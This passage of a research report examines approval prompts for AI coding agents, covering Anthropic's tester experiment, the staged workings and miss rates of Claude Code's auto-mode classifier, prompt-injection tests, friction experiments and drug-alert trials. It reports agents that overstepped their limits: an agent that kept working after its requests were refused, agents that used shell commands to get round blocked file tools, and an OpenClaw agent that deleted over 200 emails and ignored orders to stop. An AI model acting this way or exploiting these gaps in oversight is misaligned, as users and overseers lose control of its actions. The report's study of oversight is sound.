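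The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Anthropic's automated check, called auto mode, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, from which the full breakdown follows:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| **Auto mode blocked** | 137 | 800 |
| **Auto mode allowed** | 6 | 110 |

The testers did worst on the commands that auto mode missed, catching 6 out of 116 (5%), compared with 15% of those it blocked. Adding their refusals to auto mode's blocks would therefore have raised the total caught from 937 to only 943.

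Testers also caught fewer dangerous commands as prompts accumulated. They refused about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. This decline matches the assumption in Turan's fatigue model. However, each tester saw only one planted command, so the early and late figures come from different people. If the testers who reached 50 prompts were faster clickers from the start, that difference explains part of the drop.

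The staged setting could have changed the results in either direction. Testers may have been more careful because they knew someone was watching. But the files weren't theirs, so they had less to lose than a developer with a year's measurements at risk, and someone paid to finish a task has a reason to hurry. The planted commands were also chosen to be clearly dangerous, so the 13.6% mostly measures whether people read the prompt at all. It is little guide to how well they judge a request like deleting `old-results`, where even a careful reader might be unsure.

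A more serious gap is that Anthropic's account omits how many harmless commands the testers refused, so we can't tell whether long sessions made them worse at recognizing danger or only more willing to approve commands. If they refused 3% of harmless commands throughout, the rate at which Claude Code's users refuse prompts in general, their $d'$ fell from about 0.93 to 0.24, and by the end they could barely tell dangerous commands from safe ones. But if their refusals of harmless commands also dropped, from 3% to 0.5%, their $d'$ stayed at 0.93 and only their bias toward approving changed. Making approval take more effort might correct that bias.

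The experiment also never varied how much effort it took to approve or refuse. It shows that an ordinary prompt performed badly, but a more demanding one might perform well or just as badly.

### How auto mode takes over the decision

Anthropic made auto mode the default for individual and team plans in August 2026. Under this system an action goes through up to six steps:

1. Claude Code checks the action against lists of permitted ones. Reading and searching files needs no further review, and neither does anything that the user has narrowly allowed. Very broad rules, such as allowing any Python program, don't apply while auto mode is on.
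2. Edits to files inside the project directory also go ahead, because the user can inspect and reverse them later with version control.
3. Everything else, including most shell commands and web requests, goes to a classifier, which is a second language model. It receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of files and web pages. The agent therefore can't argue for its own proposal, and an attacker can't plant text in a file to sway the classifier.
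4. The classifier first gives a bare yes or no, under instructions to lean towards blocking. If it clears the action, the action runs.
5. If it doesn't, the classifier considers the same action again, this time reasoning at length before it answers.
6. If the answer is still to block, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach without working around the block. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Where there is no user to ask, as in an automated run, it ends the process.

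The second pass is meant to reduce needless refusals. In tests on 10,000 actions from Anthropic employees' own work, the first pass alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, while the two passes together blocked 0.4%. But adding the second pass also led to more unsafe approvals. In 52 real cases where an agent had exceeded its instructions, the full system missed 17%.

A needless block usually means the agent has to try once more, and it takes none of the user's time. $B$ from the previous section is then small, which lowers the maximum risk at which an action should be approved. An automated reviewer can therefore be more cautious than a person whose every refusal interrupts the work.

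Auto mode removes effort from the great majority of approvals, but it makes a few actions much harder to approve than to refuse. Anthropic designed the classifier never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, even at the user's request. A user who still wants to send them has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Organisations can add their own rules of this kind. The classifier lifts other blocks once the user names the specific danger, as with the force push described earlier.

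Wang and colleagues argued against leaving such decisions to a model. They wrote that only users know what they want, and that even a perfect model cannot infer a wish the user never expressed. The classifier's mistakes partly support this argument. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. For example, when a user said "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), it took this as permission for a force push. In other cases it relied on the user's approval of a similar action earlier in the session, so an approval given without reading can count as evidence that the user agreed to a later action.

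But in the tester experiment, people clicking through prompts did not express their wishes any more reliably. Anthropic also examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained an action that the user had not explicitly requested and that did serious harm, on the level of deleting rows from a production database. In auto mode, 2.4% did. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode. Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, so the manual sessions may have involved riskier work.

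In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval, but notes that it still let through 11% of the dangerous commands. He worries less about accidents than about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. In a test that Anthropic commissioned from the company Trajectory Labs, none of 720 such attacks succeeded against Anthropic's newest models in auto mode. Willison wants more independent confirmation. He describes a software package whose instructions tell the agent to download files with a second program, which then steals the user's data. He doesn't see how any version of auto mode could stop that.

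The test with 720 attacks could also show very little about auto mode, because the models resisted nearly all of them without it. With auto mode off and no other safeguards on, only 0.09% succeeded on average. Willison prefers to keep agents away from data and tools that could do harm, which would protect the user even when a person or machine reviews a command poorly.

### Which prompts still need a person

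These results weaken the case for making ordinary prompts harder to approve. An automated check caught 89% of the planted commands without needing anyone's attention, so making approval harder would be worthwhile only if it helped people catch nearly as many. Anthropic concedes that someone who carefully reviews every action may do better than the classifier, but the approval data suggest that few people review that carefully.

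For the prompts that remain, the case for friction is stronger than before. Suppose one action in a thousand is harmful, and the classifier blocks 83% of harmful actions and 0.4% of harmless ones. Then about 17% of the actions it blocks are harmful. If one action in a hundred is harmful, the figure is 68%. These are rough estimates because the two error rates come from different sets of actions. Both are far above 2%, the point at which refusing without reading becomes a less serious mistake than approving without reading. Such prompts should also be infrequent, which limits the time lost to friction and makes people less likely to stop noticing them. At Gusto, a payroll company that uses auto mode, only about 10% of sessions include any block.

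Easy approval is risky when the agent returns to manual approval after repeated blocks. In the experiment, testers had approved 800 of the 937 commands that auto mode blocked. If people did the same after three blocks in a row, the decision would pass to the user, the less reliable reviewer, just when the agent was most likely to be doing something wrong. A user who knows about the blocks would presumably look harder than the testers did, but the experiment did not include that situation.

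Yan's study gives some reason to doubt that showing people fewer, better-chosen prompts is enough. In one group, a model approved eight of the 18 actions itself and sent the other ten to participants, including all seven that overreached. These participants saw far fewer pointless prompts than the group that judged every action, but they refused 53.9% of the overreaching actions, while the other group refused 59.6%. Both groups saw the same description of each action.

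### When no does not stop the agent

So far this report has assumed that refusing a harmful action prevents it. One developer interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* was debugging with Codex in a mode that was supposed to ask permission, and refused several of its requests. After a while the agent stopped asking but kept working, and the developer concluded that it had found a way around the refusals. *Let the Agent Do It?* points out that continuing is not necessarily a violation, since agents are built to look for alternatives. The new route may have been acceptable, but the developer had no way to tell whether it was.

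A user who refuses to let an agent open a password file may object to that one command or to anything that requires the password. Most approval prompts record only the first objection. To express the second, the user has to write instructions, which takes more work than any form of approval.

Even an explicit block on one tool can leave other routes open. In 77 of the 290 reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, a restriction on an agent's built-in file tools did not cover shell commands, so an agent that could not open a file with its reading tool could print the contents with `cat` instead. One approval is enough for a harmful result, so a reviewer has to refuse every route to prevent it. If four different commands could produce that result, and a reviewer had an independent 60% chance of refusing each, the reviewer would refuse all four only 13% of the time. A reviewer who has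 just refused one command is probably more alert to the next, which would improve those odds, but a tired reviewer who wants the questions to stop would make them worse.

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who directs alignment work at Meta's superintelligence lab, found out how much effort it can take to refuse an AI agent's action. She was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers and direct by chat message, to sort her email. TechBriefly's *openclaw ai agent ignores instructions wipes 200 emails for meta director* (2026) reports that she told it to suggest what to archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to". The agent had worked well for weeks on a small test inbox, but it deleted more than 200 messages from her real one.

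The screenshots she posted, reproduced by Willison (2026), show the agent running one deletion command after another, including one labelled "Nuclear option", while she asks what is going on. She used her phone to order it to stop, but it kept going until she ran to the computer (Krebs on Security, 2026). IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* quotes a message in which she told the agent afterwards that she had had to kill every process on the machine.

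According to Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok*, Yue suspects that the size of the real inbox triggered compaction, in which an agent condenses a long session to fit the model's limits and can lose earlier instructions. Such a loss would not be unusual. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* counts 28 reports in which an instruction dropped out of the agent's working text this way, and 38 in which the agent ignored an instruction that was still there.

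Yan concludes that an instruction in ordinary language is not necessarily an enforced limit. An approval prompt built into the software holds the action until someone answers, so if the user is away, the action is only delayed. Yue had told the agent to wait for her approval, but it went ahead without it and ignored her orders to stop, so making approval harder would not have saved her email.

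## Which kinds of added effort help people stop bad agent actions?

When a prompt holds an action until someone answers, a designer can require the reviewer to do something first, for example read about the action's effects, write a reason, question the agent's plan, or wait. Researchers have tested several of these requirements in controlled experiments, most of them in 2026. Only a few of the experiments involved agents' actions, so part of the evidence comes from people judging an AI's advice or its edits to their writing.

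### Reading what the action would do

The clearest evidence on approvals comes from Hossain and colleagues, whose 80 volunteers made 960 decisions using four screens. The simplest screen gave a short description of the action. Another added the exact details, such as the tool, file and recipient. A third also showed the user's original instructions and a log of everything the agent had done, in order.

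The fullest screen quoted the user's restriction and stated the action's overall effect. It contained the same facts as the log, but rearranged and with the important steps highlighted. In the invoice example, it showed that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that approving would send it to the auditor. It did not label this a violation, so the reviewer still had to compare the effect with the restriction.

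| Screen | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time | Discrimination, $d'$ | Leaning, $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s | 1.26 | 0.75 |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s | 1.45 | 0.56 |
| Full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s | 1.60 | 0.35 |
| Stated effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s | 1.77 | 0.19 |

The last two columns show the results of applying the signal detection formulas to the pooled counts. Discrimination improved with each screen, and the lean towards yes weakened. If people had discriminated as well as they did with the fullest screen but refused no more harmless requests than before, they would have approved about 35% of the harmful ones. The further fall to 24% came from people being more willing to refuse.

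If an unsafe approval is fifty times as bad as a needless refusal ($H = 50$, $B = 1$), the fullest screen is better than the short description when more than about 0.4% of requests are harmful. Counting the extra 17 seconds per decision raises that threshold to about 0.7%, assuming a needless refusal wastes five minutes. The harmful share is likely to be far higher than 0.7% when a prompt appears only because an automatic reviewer has blocked the action.

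These break-even figures are uncertain, because the rise in needless refusals is only seven requests out of 120. A simple 95% interval runs from a fall of 2 percentage points to a rise of 14. A 14-point rise would put the break-even share at about 0.9% before counting time.

Showing exact details took 7 more seconds and cut unsafe approvals by 12 points. Adding the log took another 15 seconds and cut them by a further 11 points. Rearranging the log then seemed to save time and prevent more mistakes, but the evidence for this is weaker. After statistical adjustment, the difference in unsafe approvals between the two most detailed screens was 7.9 points in favour of the one that stated the effect, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. With only 20 people per screen, chance could explain this difference. The evidence for the time saving, about 5 seconds, is slightly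 stronger, with an interval from 0.1 to 11 seconds.

If the difference is real, time spent on a decision is a poor measure of its quality, since people who had the log took longer and let more harm through. They had to work out for themselves how a selection of raw rows several steps earlier related to the file in front of them. Even stating the effect didn't help when the harm depended on a chain of several steps. On each of the two most detailed screens, people approved 7 of 30 such requests.

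Half of the requests were harmful, so the volunteers had good reason to stay alert. Hossain and colleagues expect habituation to become the main risk when harmful requests are rare. They also showed the volunteers only correct statements, but in real use a program would have to produce those statements. Their own program traces which files an agent used to build other files and compares the result with the user's restriction. It flagged 107 of 120 prepared violations and raised false alerts on 5 of 120 harmless actions.

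Without the comparison with the user's own words, the program caught only 30 of the 80 violations that depended on earlier steps, instead of 69, and its false alerts tripled. A general warning about sensitive data would therefore be a poor substitute. Hossain and colleagues have not yet tested whether reviewers notice when a stated effect is wrong, and a confident but mistaken statement could encourage automation bias.

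### Writing a reason

A designer can also make reviewers explain their answers. *Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026) tested this with students on a US data science course. Each student wrote a short proposal for a data analysis, and GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, suggested eight revisions, four sound and four deliberately flawed. One flawed suggestion supported the student's hypothesis with a made-up theory and fictitious references.

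One group of 65 students accepted or rejected each suggestion with a click, and another group of 64 also had to write a brief reason for each decision.

| | Flawed suggestions accepted | Sound suggestions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| **Click only** | 65% | 81% |
| **Click and written reason** | 41% | 86% |

The small rise for sound suggestions could be due to chance, but there is no sign that students rejected more of everything. Discrimination, calculated with the same formulas as before, rose from about 0.49 to 1.31.

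Students had to give reasons for rejecting suggestions as well as for accepting them, so the requirement added effort without making acceptance harder than rejection. The result is good evidence for making people explain their decisions, but it doesn't support making approval harder than refusal. If only acceptance had required a reason, students might have read just as carefully, or they might have rejected suggestions to avoid writing.

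The reasons students wrote were often poor. They accepted flawed suggestions with reasons such as "it's reasonable" and "extra evidence always nice". Some rejected every flawed suggestion with the same words, "Not really necessary". Tao and colleagues' design shows that the requirement worked but not how. Perhaps students read more carefully because they knew they would have to write a reason, even if the one they wrote was poor. A manager who read such reasons afterwards would learn little about how well anyone had checked the suggestions.

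Requiring a separate click for each suggestion barely changed how many students accepted all eight. In a third group, 62 students could accept all eight at once, and 32% did. Among students who had to click on each suggestion separately, 31% still accepted them all. Among those who had to write reasons, 16% did, although the difference from the click-only group was not quite statistically significant.

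Among students who did not accept everything, writing reasons raised the median time for all eight decisions from about two minutes to five, or roughly 22 extra seconds per suggestion. Suppose a reviewer of agent actions gained as much from writing reasons as these students did and spent the same extra time. With the same values of $H$ and $B$ and five minutes lost to each needless refusal, the requirement would be worthwhile once about 0.6% of requests were harmful. That is close to the figure for the fullest approval screen.

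But making people write doesn't always help. In *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026), 150 people planned a trip and researched a presentation with a chatbot that tried to steer them at ten points. At one of these, it praised a hotel that had lower ratings and a higher price than the alternative. For some participants, an animated dog barked when a separate program monitoring the conversation detected manipulation.

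People followed the chatbot's steering 71.7% of the time with no help, 53.7% with a warning they could dismiss, and 63.0% when they had to type a reply to the warning before continuing. With the dismissible warning, the share choosing the worse hotel also fell from 50% to 13%. The difference between the two kinds of warning could easily be chance, so requiring a reply may not have done any harm, but the experiment provides no evidence that it helped.

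Writing may have helped the students and not these participants because the students had to defend a particular decision, while people using the chatbot could type anything in reply to the warning and then make their choice. The chatbot users also had to reply often. Based on Poonsiriwong and colleagues' error counts, the program interrupted each of them about 13 times in 28 turns, and around 30% of these interruptions came where the script contained no manipulation. Having to reply to every false alarm can teach people to type something quickly and move on.

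### Thinking before accepting

The required reply is an example of cognitive forcing, which means designs that make people think before they can accept an AI's output. For example, people may have to give their own answer before seeing the AI's, or ask for its recommendation instead of receiving it automatically. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such designs in an experiment with 199 people. Participants who used these designs followed wrong recommendations less often than those who saw the AI's recommendation with an explanation.

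However, Vasconcelos and colleagues point out that the designs also made people less likely to follow correct recommendations. At least part of the effect was therefore a greater tendency to reject recommendations, whether or not they were correct, which is worthwhile only if harmful requests are common enough.

The benefit also varied between people, and was larger for those with a high need for cognition, psychologists' term for a liking for effortful thinking. This is a weakness in a safety measure, because the people who most need help with checking may be those who dislike effortful thinking.

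In another trial, published by Vejandla and colleagues in *Scientific Reports* in 2026 and summarised by Poonsiriwong and colleagues, 373 participants judged the risk of violence in psychiatric cases with the help of AI recommendations. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias that the recommendations introduced, particularly among people with a low need for cognition. This may be because bias is hard to see in a single case. If an AI overstates the risk for one group of patients, each recommendation can look reasonable, and thinking longer about it won't reveal the pattern. Reviewers who looked at `report.csv` without its history were in a similar position.

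Where a designer can reliably do some of the reviewer's work, leaving it to the reviewer to keep them engaged seems to be a mistake. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (de Jong, Paananen and colleagues, 2025), 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network and 210 corrected short texts, all with AI suggestions. Some saw only part of the explanation for a suggestion, to encourage them to work out the rest. They accepted fewer wrong suggestions than people who saw no explanation, but people who saw the full explanation accepted fewer still. This fits the comparison between the log and the stated effect.

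Forcing can also target an agent's plan before the agent acts. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI's plan for a writing task along with the draft it produced. Some had to answer questions about the assumptions behind the plan, some about what would happen if a key step changed, and some both. The questions about assumptions reduced overreliance most, without adding to mental load. Asking both kinds appeared no better and perhaps worse. Participants thought the what-if questions were more helpful, however, so a company choosing prompts by user ratings would probably have picked the less effective kind.

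For `old-results`, a question about assumptions might be "What makes the agent think these files are disposable?" This prompts the developer to look for an assumption that might be false, whereas a request to reflect on whether deletion is a good idea doesn't tell them what to check.

Extra research can even make people more confident in a mistake. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied people checking answers from an early version of GPT-4, which they knew was usually right. After researching the answers online, participants became more confident in them, including the wrong ones. This may be due to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. People who start by assuming that the AI is probably right may interpret what they find as support for its answer.

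In a separate study with 192 people, Recchia and colleagues gave half of them the model's arguments for both possible answers to each question. This improved accuracy when the model was wrong, but not overall. The model was right on three quarters of the questions, so losses on those could easily cancel out the gains on the rest. This problem is worse for approval prompts. If only one request in a hundred is harmful, arguments against every request will mostly be arguments against harmless ones. An argument for refusing is more useful on prompts that an automatic check has marked as suspicious.

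### Making rules in advance

People can also think through their decisions once, before the agent starts, and save them as rules. Yan compared this with approving each action separately and with having a model decide which actions to show people. Participants who wrote rules mostly chose "ask", so they still had to make the decisions during the simulated day.

They then approved two thirds of the overreaching requests they were asked about, well above the rate in the other two groups, and had the highest approval rate for each of the seven overreaching actions. For example, they approved 65% of requests to read recent bank transactions, compared with 35% among people who judged everything.

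Part of this gap could arise because someone who had set "never" for private data saw no prompts about it, which left the less cautious people to answer. But that can't explain the whole gap. Even if every action that a "never" rule blocked counts as a refusal, 60% of the rule-writers' overreaching actions went ahead, compared with 40% in the group that judged each action. Yan found a similar gap among the people recruited while assignment was still random, although only 16 of them wrote rules.

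Yan's data do not show why this happened. People who had written rules may have felt that they had already dealt with safety. Participants in all three groups reported a high degree of control, so the rule-writers evidently did not notice that they were less well protected. Participants also did not always follow their earlier opinions. Before the simulated day, some said the assistant should never take a certain action, then chose "ask" for that category. When the action came up, they approved it in 24 of 56 cases.

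A "never" rule would have worked well for private data, because all the actions there were overreach, but the rule-writers could not have known that in advance, and only 10 of the 35 chose it. For money, messages and deletion, a "never" rule would also have blocked things the user had asked for. The rule-writers put their effort into a general question they could not answer well, and little of that effort helped them with the particular actions. Writing rules also saved little time. The group spent an average of 129 seconds on permissions, including the time to write the rules, compared with 142 seconds for people who judged every action.

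### Waiting, typing and second approvers

There is little evidence on simpler kinds of friction. *Who Thinks First?* (2026) compared three versions of a writing chatbot. One was available immediately, one unlocked after people engaged with the task themselves, and one unlocked after a matching wait. People who had to engage reported more effort than those with immediate access, but no more than those who only waited. A test of approval prompts would also need a matched wait to separate the effect of thinking from that of delay, but it would need to measure people's decisions rather than how much effort they felt they made.

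Waiting can also get in the way of reading. One of Chen and Gero's designs repeatedly cut off people's access to the chatbot's reply on a timer. This raised their ratings of physical demand almost as much as the design that made them hold down four keys. One participant described having to work out "how to deal with this sudden loss of info" instead of developing ideas. A timer that only keeps the yes button inactive would be less disruptive, since the reviewer could read in the meantime. It is unknown whether reviewers would do so or look at another window until the button became active.

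Software has used typed confirmation for years, usually before someone deletes something valuable. A search found no controlled tests of it in AI approval prompts. Mechanical effort alone may do little, judging by the students who accepted eight suggestions with eight separate clicks. A better version might ask the developer to type something they can learn only by looking, such as the date of the newest file in the directory, instead of the name `old-results`. The developer would then have to do some of the reading that makes the decision better.

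Requiring a second approver makes approving take more effort than refusing, because both people must approve but either can refuse. How much this helps depends on whether the two make the same mistakes. If two reviewers used the short description in Hossain and colleagues' experiment and judged independently, they would both approve 30% of harmful requests and 84% of harmless ones. Discrimination would rise from 1.26 for one reviewer to about 1.51 for the pair. If most requests were harmless, the reviewers would spend a combined 31 seconds or so on each request. One reviewer with the fullest screen did slightly better on both harmful and harmless requests, in 33 seconds.

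Real reviewers would be less independent than that. If the screen leaves out where `report.csv` came from, a second person is likely to miss the problem for the same reason as the first. Either may also read less carefully because someone else is checking. A second approver should help more if they know something the first does not, such as what the measurements in `old-results` were for.

### Testing effort on yes alone

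None of these experiments made approving harder than refusing. The screens added reading whichever answer people gave, the students had to justify their answer either way, and the forcing designs came before people decided. The results therefore support adding certain kinds of effort to approval prompts, but they don't show whether approval should require more effort than refusal.

A suitable experiment would vary the effort for each answer separately:

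| | No takes one key | No takes typing |
|---|---|---|
| **Yes takes one key** | An ordinary prompt | Refusing is harder |
| **Yes takes typing** | Approving is harder | Both are equally hard |

If typing makes people pay attention, they should get better at telling good actions from bad when both answers require it. If typing only discourages the answer that requires it, people should refuse more often when only approval requires typing and approve more often when only refusal does, but they should be no better at telling good actions from bad. Running each version with and without a statement of the action's effect, for eight groups in total, would show whether typing still helps once people know the effect.

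Harmful requests would have to be rare, perhaps two in a hundred, and some should look routine. A few of the harmless ones should look alarming, because making approval take more effort is most likely to make people refuse those without reading them. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a fall in unsafe approvals from 55% to 45%, researchers would need about 390 decisions on harmful requests in each group. At two per person, that is around 200 people per group and 1,600 in all, or more if the same person tends to give the same answer both times. The study would be large but not unrealistic, given that Anthropic's experiment used 1,053 testers.

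Participants should also be able to turn the prompts off, as most users of real agents can. According to *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, people let agents act without asking to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. Making approval harder would give them another reason to turn the prompts off. Suppose it reduced unsafe approvals from 55% to 45% among people who kept the prompts on, but led 18% of people to turn them off. About as many harmful actions would go ahead as before.

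## What happens when overruling a machine takes more effort than agreeing with it?

Nobody has yet tested an AI approval prompt in which approving takes extra work but refusing doesn't, but hospitals tried the same idea on doctors years ago. When a doctor orders a drug and the ordering software shows a warning, the doctor has to make an extra effort to override it and prescribe the drug. Two randomised trials of this arrangement had very different results.

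### Two trials in prescribing

Meeker and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing Among Primary Care Practices*, tried to reduce antibiotic prescriptions for illnesses such as colds and flu, which antibiotics don't help. They worked with 248 clinicians at 47 practices in Boston and Los Angeles for 18 months. At some practices, clinicians who ordered an antibiotic for one of these illnesses had to type a justification, which colleagues could read in the patient's record, but they could cancel the order without writing anything.

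At the practices with the justification prompt, the rate of inappropriate prescribing fell from 23.2% to 5.2%. Much of that drop would probably have happened anyway, since the rate at the control practices also fell, from 24.1% to 13.1%. Allowing for this, the prompt cut the rate by about 7 percentage points (95% interval 2.9 to 9.1).

The improvement did not last after the prompt was removed. CIDRAP's *Peer comparison may yield lasting boost in antibiotic stewardship* reports that the rate in the justification group rose from 6.1% to 10.2% over the following year, while the control group's fell from 14.2% to 11.8%. (These rates differ slightly from the trial's because they come from a different statistical model.) Another group had received monthly emails comparing their prescribing with that of the best performers. Their rate rose only from 4.8% to 6.3%, still significantly lower than the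 control group's. The emails added no effort to any prescription, so adding effort was not the only way to improve prescribing, or the most durable one.

There is little evidence that patients were harmed. *Comparative Effects of Antimicrobial Stewardship Interventions on Pediatric Antibiotic Prescribing*, a review of eight trials in children, found that methods based on accountability and feedback reduced or improved antibiotic use more consistently than other methods. In the trials that reported these outcomes, children did not return to the doctor or go to hospital more often, and they did not get sicker.

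The other trial concerned the blood thinner warfarin and the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Patients who take both are much more likely to bleed. In August 2006, Brian Strom and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania randomly assigned nearly 2,000 resident physicians and nurse practitioners to two groups. In the control group, pharmacists continued to phone clinicians who ordered both drugs. In the other group, the software blocked the order. To override it, a clinician had to call the pharmacy or enter the one accepted reason, preventing a type of pneumonia. Penn Medicine, the university's medical organisation, called this a "deliberately inconvenient method".

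The block changed behaviour far more than the phone calls did. Strom and Schinnar (2011) report in *Evaluating Health Information Technology’s Clinical Effects* that clinicians dropped the order after 57% of the 194 alerts, meaning they did not re-enter it within ten minutes. In the control group, they dropped 13.5% of the 148 orders that would have triggered an alert. The effect was greatest in the first three months and then steadily declined, but the groups still differed at the end.

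The university's ethics board at first questioned whether the trial was ethical, because the alert seemed so certain to work that withholding it from the control group would be wrong. About six months later, the board stopped the trial because the alert had delayed or prevented needed treatment for four patients. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and a critically ill patient did not get it as protection against infection. Two others waited one and three days for warfarin. Their records showed no infection or clot that the delays could have caused, but the four were among only 52 patients in the alert group who had triggered alerts, or about one in 13.

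The trial's main measure could not have revealed this problem, because it counted every dropped order as a success, even when the patient needed the drug. The result shows that clinicians became more likely to drop orders, but not that they got better at telling dangerous orders from necessary ones. Strom and Schinnar concede that they don't know whether the benefits outweighed the harms, because finding out would require reviewing the records of patients who received both drugs.

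The wording of the alert may have contributed. It described an exception for clinicians who urgently needed to add the antibiotic, but none for those adding warfarin, who were instructed to stop the antibiotic first. Two of the four delays involved warfarin.

Friction reduced prescribing in both trials, but refusals affected the patients very differently. Someone with a cold loses almost nothing by going home without an antibiotic, so $B$, the harm from a needless refusal, is close to zero. But some patients need warfarin and the antibiotic together. Penn Medicine says that about 300 patients a year receive both, sometimes for good reason, as with some people who have HIV. The effort also differed between the trials, because a clinician can type a sentence immediately but may have to wait for a pharmacist.

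A milder alert can also do harm if it discourages something patients need. Almost all the studies reviewed in *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* reported better prescribing, but the review also mentions an alert meant to shorten courses of preventive antibiotics in heart surgery. Surgical site infections rose after the alert was introduced.

Strom concluded that hard alerts "should be used extremely judiciously", according to HCPLive. His example of a suitable case was prescribing isotretinoin, an acne drug that can cause birth defects, to a pregnant woman. Approving that prescription could cause severe harm, while refusing it would leave her with acne.

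### What override rates can and cannot show

Clinicians can dismiss most drug alerts with a click, and they usually do. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) estimates that clinicians override 79.8% of alerts about drug interactions, with individual studies ranging from 55.4% to 95.7%. *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024) pooled 16 studies and estimated the rate at 90%.

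Like the 97% approval rate in Claude Code, these figures don't prove carelessness, since many alerts may not matter for the particular patient. Estimates of how many overrides are mistakes vary so much that an average would mean little. O'Sullivan and colleagues found studies in which 3.2% of overrides were inappropriate and others in which more than 90% were. Only five of their 44 studies looked at what happened to patients.

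Making overrides harder does not always reduce them much. At the hospital in *Physicians' responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides*, doctors who wanted to override an alert had to contact a pharmacist for a password that changed daily. They still overrode 65.3% of alerts. But the pharmacist explained the danger before giving them the password, so they could no longer override an alert by accident, a benefit that the override rate doesn't measure.

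A Shanghai eye, ear, nose and throat hospital used three levels of effort side by side. Its software flagged 123,914 outpatient and emergency prescriptions in 2024, about 5% of the total. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, give these results:

| What the doctor had to do | Flagged prescriptions | Share not issued |
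|---|---|---|
| Nothing, after a reminder | 52,146 | 1.0% |
| Revise the prescription or give a reason | 68,341 | 54.2% |
| Revise the prescription | 3,427 | 96.9% |

The hospital did not assign these levels at random, so the table exaggerates the effect of effort if the stricter levels covered more obvious errors. One rule on the dose of a nasal spray for children accounts for 37% of all the prescriptions stopped. The software flagged two to four such prescriptions a month before pharmacists revised that rule in April 2024, and 3,022 in May. The figures therefore measure how well doctors complied with the hospital's rules, some of which were changing.

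When doctors did write a reason, only 3% of their prescriptions were stopped. Hardly anyone checked the reasons. Pharmacists reviewed 1,384 of the flagged prescriptions, and if they didn't respond within 30 seconds, the software issued the drug. They disapproved 220 times, but doctors could overrule them by writing another reason. Doctors did this in 60 cases, and 58 of those prescriptions went ahead. The hospital had made it harder to object to a prescription than to let it through at the only stage where a second expert looked at it.

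### The private cost of disagreeing

Prescribing software warns doctors about drugs they have already chosen. In courts and welfare offices, software often recommends a decision about a person before an official has made one, and the official can follow the recommendation or depart from it. If departing requires a written reason or a supervisor's signature and agreeing requires neither, agreeing is easier even when the recommendation is wrong.

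McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, model a judge who decides whether to release a defendant before trial. The loss is $H$ if the judge releases someone who goes on to offend, and $B$ if the judge jails someone who would not have offended. As with approval prompts, the judge should release the defendant if the chance of an offence is below $B/(B+H)$.

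McLaughlin and Spiess then add a private cost for being wrong after going against the algorithm. Suppose the algorithm recommends jail, the judge releases the defendant anyway, and the defendant offends. The judge may face an audit or public blame, which adds $\Delta_J$ to the cost of the mistake. Jailing a harmless defendant whom the algorithm recommended releasing likewise adds $\Delta_R$. The judge now releases the defendant if the chance of an offence is below

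$$\frac{B}{B+H+\Delta_J}\ \text{(jail recommended)} \quad\text{or}\quad \frac{B+\Delta_R}{B+H+\Delta_R}\ \text{(release recommended)}.$$

With $B = 1$ and $H = 3$, the right threshold is 25%. If $\Delta_J = 2$ and $\Delta_R = 1$, the judge's threshold drops to about 17% when the algorithm recommends jail and rises to 40% when it recommends release. Suppose the judge considers everything, including the recommendation, and estimates that a defendant has a 20% chance of offending. The judge should release the defendant, but won't if the algorithm recommended jail.

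This can make decisions worse than they would be with no advice. In one of McLaughlin and Spiess's examples, the judge and the algorithm each have a different score, equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1, and the defendant offends if the two scores add up to 1 or more. The algorithm recommends jail whenever its score is above one half. With the same $B$ and $H$, a judge working alone loses an average of 0.375 per defendant. A judge who combines the recommendation sensibly with their own score halves that loss to about 0.19. But if the private costs are so high that the judge always follows the recommendation and ignores their own score, the loss is 0.5.

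Paperwork works differently from blame, because the official has to do it even when the override is correct. In McLaughlin and Spiess's model, a judge who is certain that a defendant is harmless releases them despite a jail recommendation, since there is no mistake to be blamed for. But if departing from the recommendation means filling in a form, every such release takes extra effort. Once that burden is as large as $B$, the judge never departs, even when certain, so a long form can block the most clearly justified overrides.

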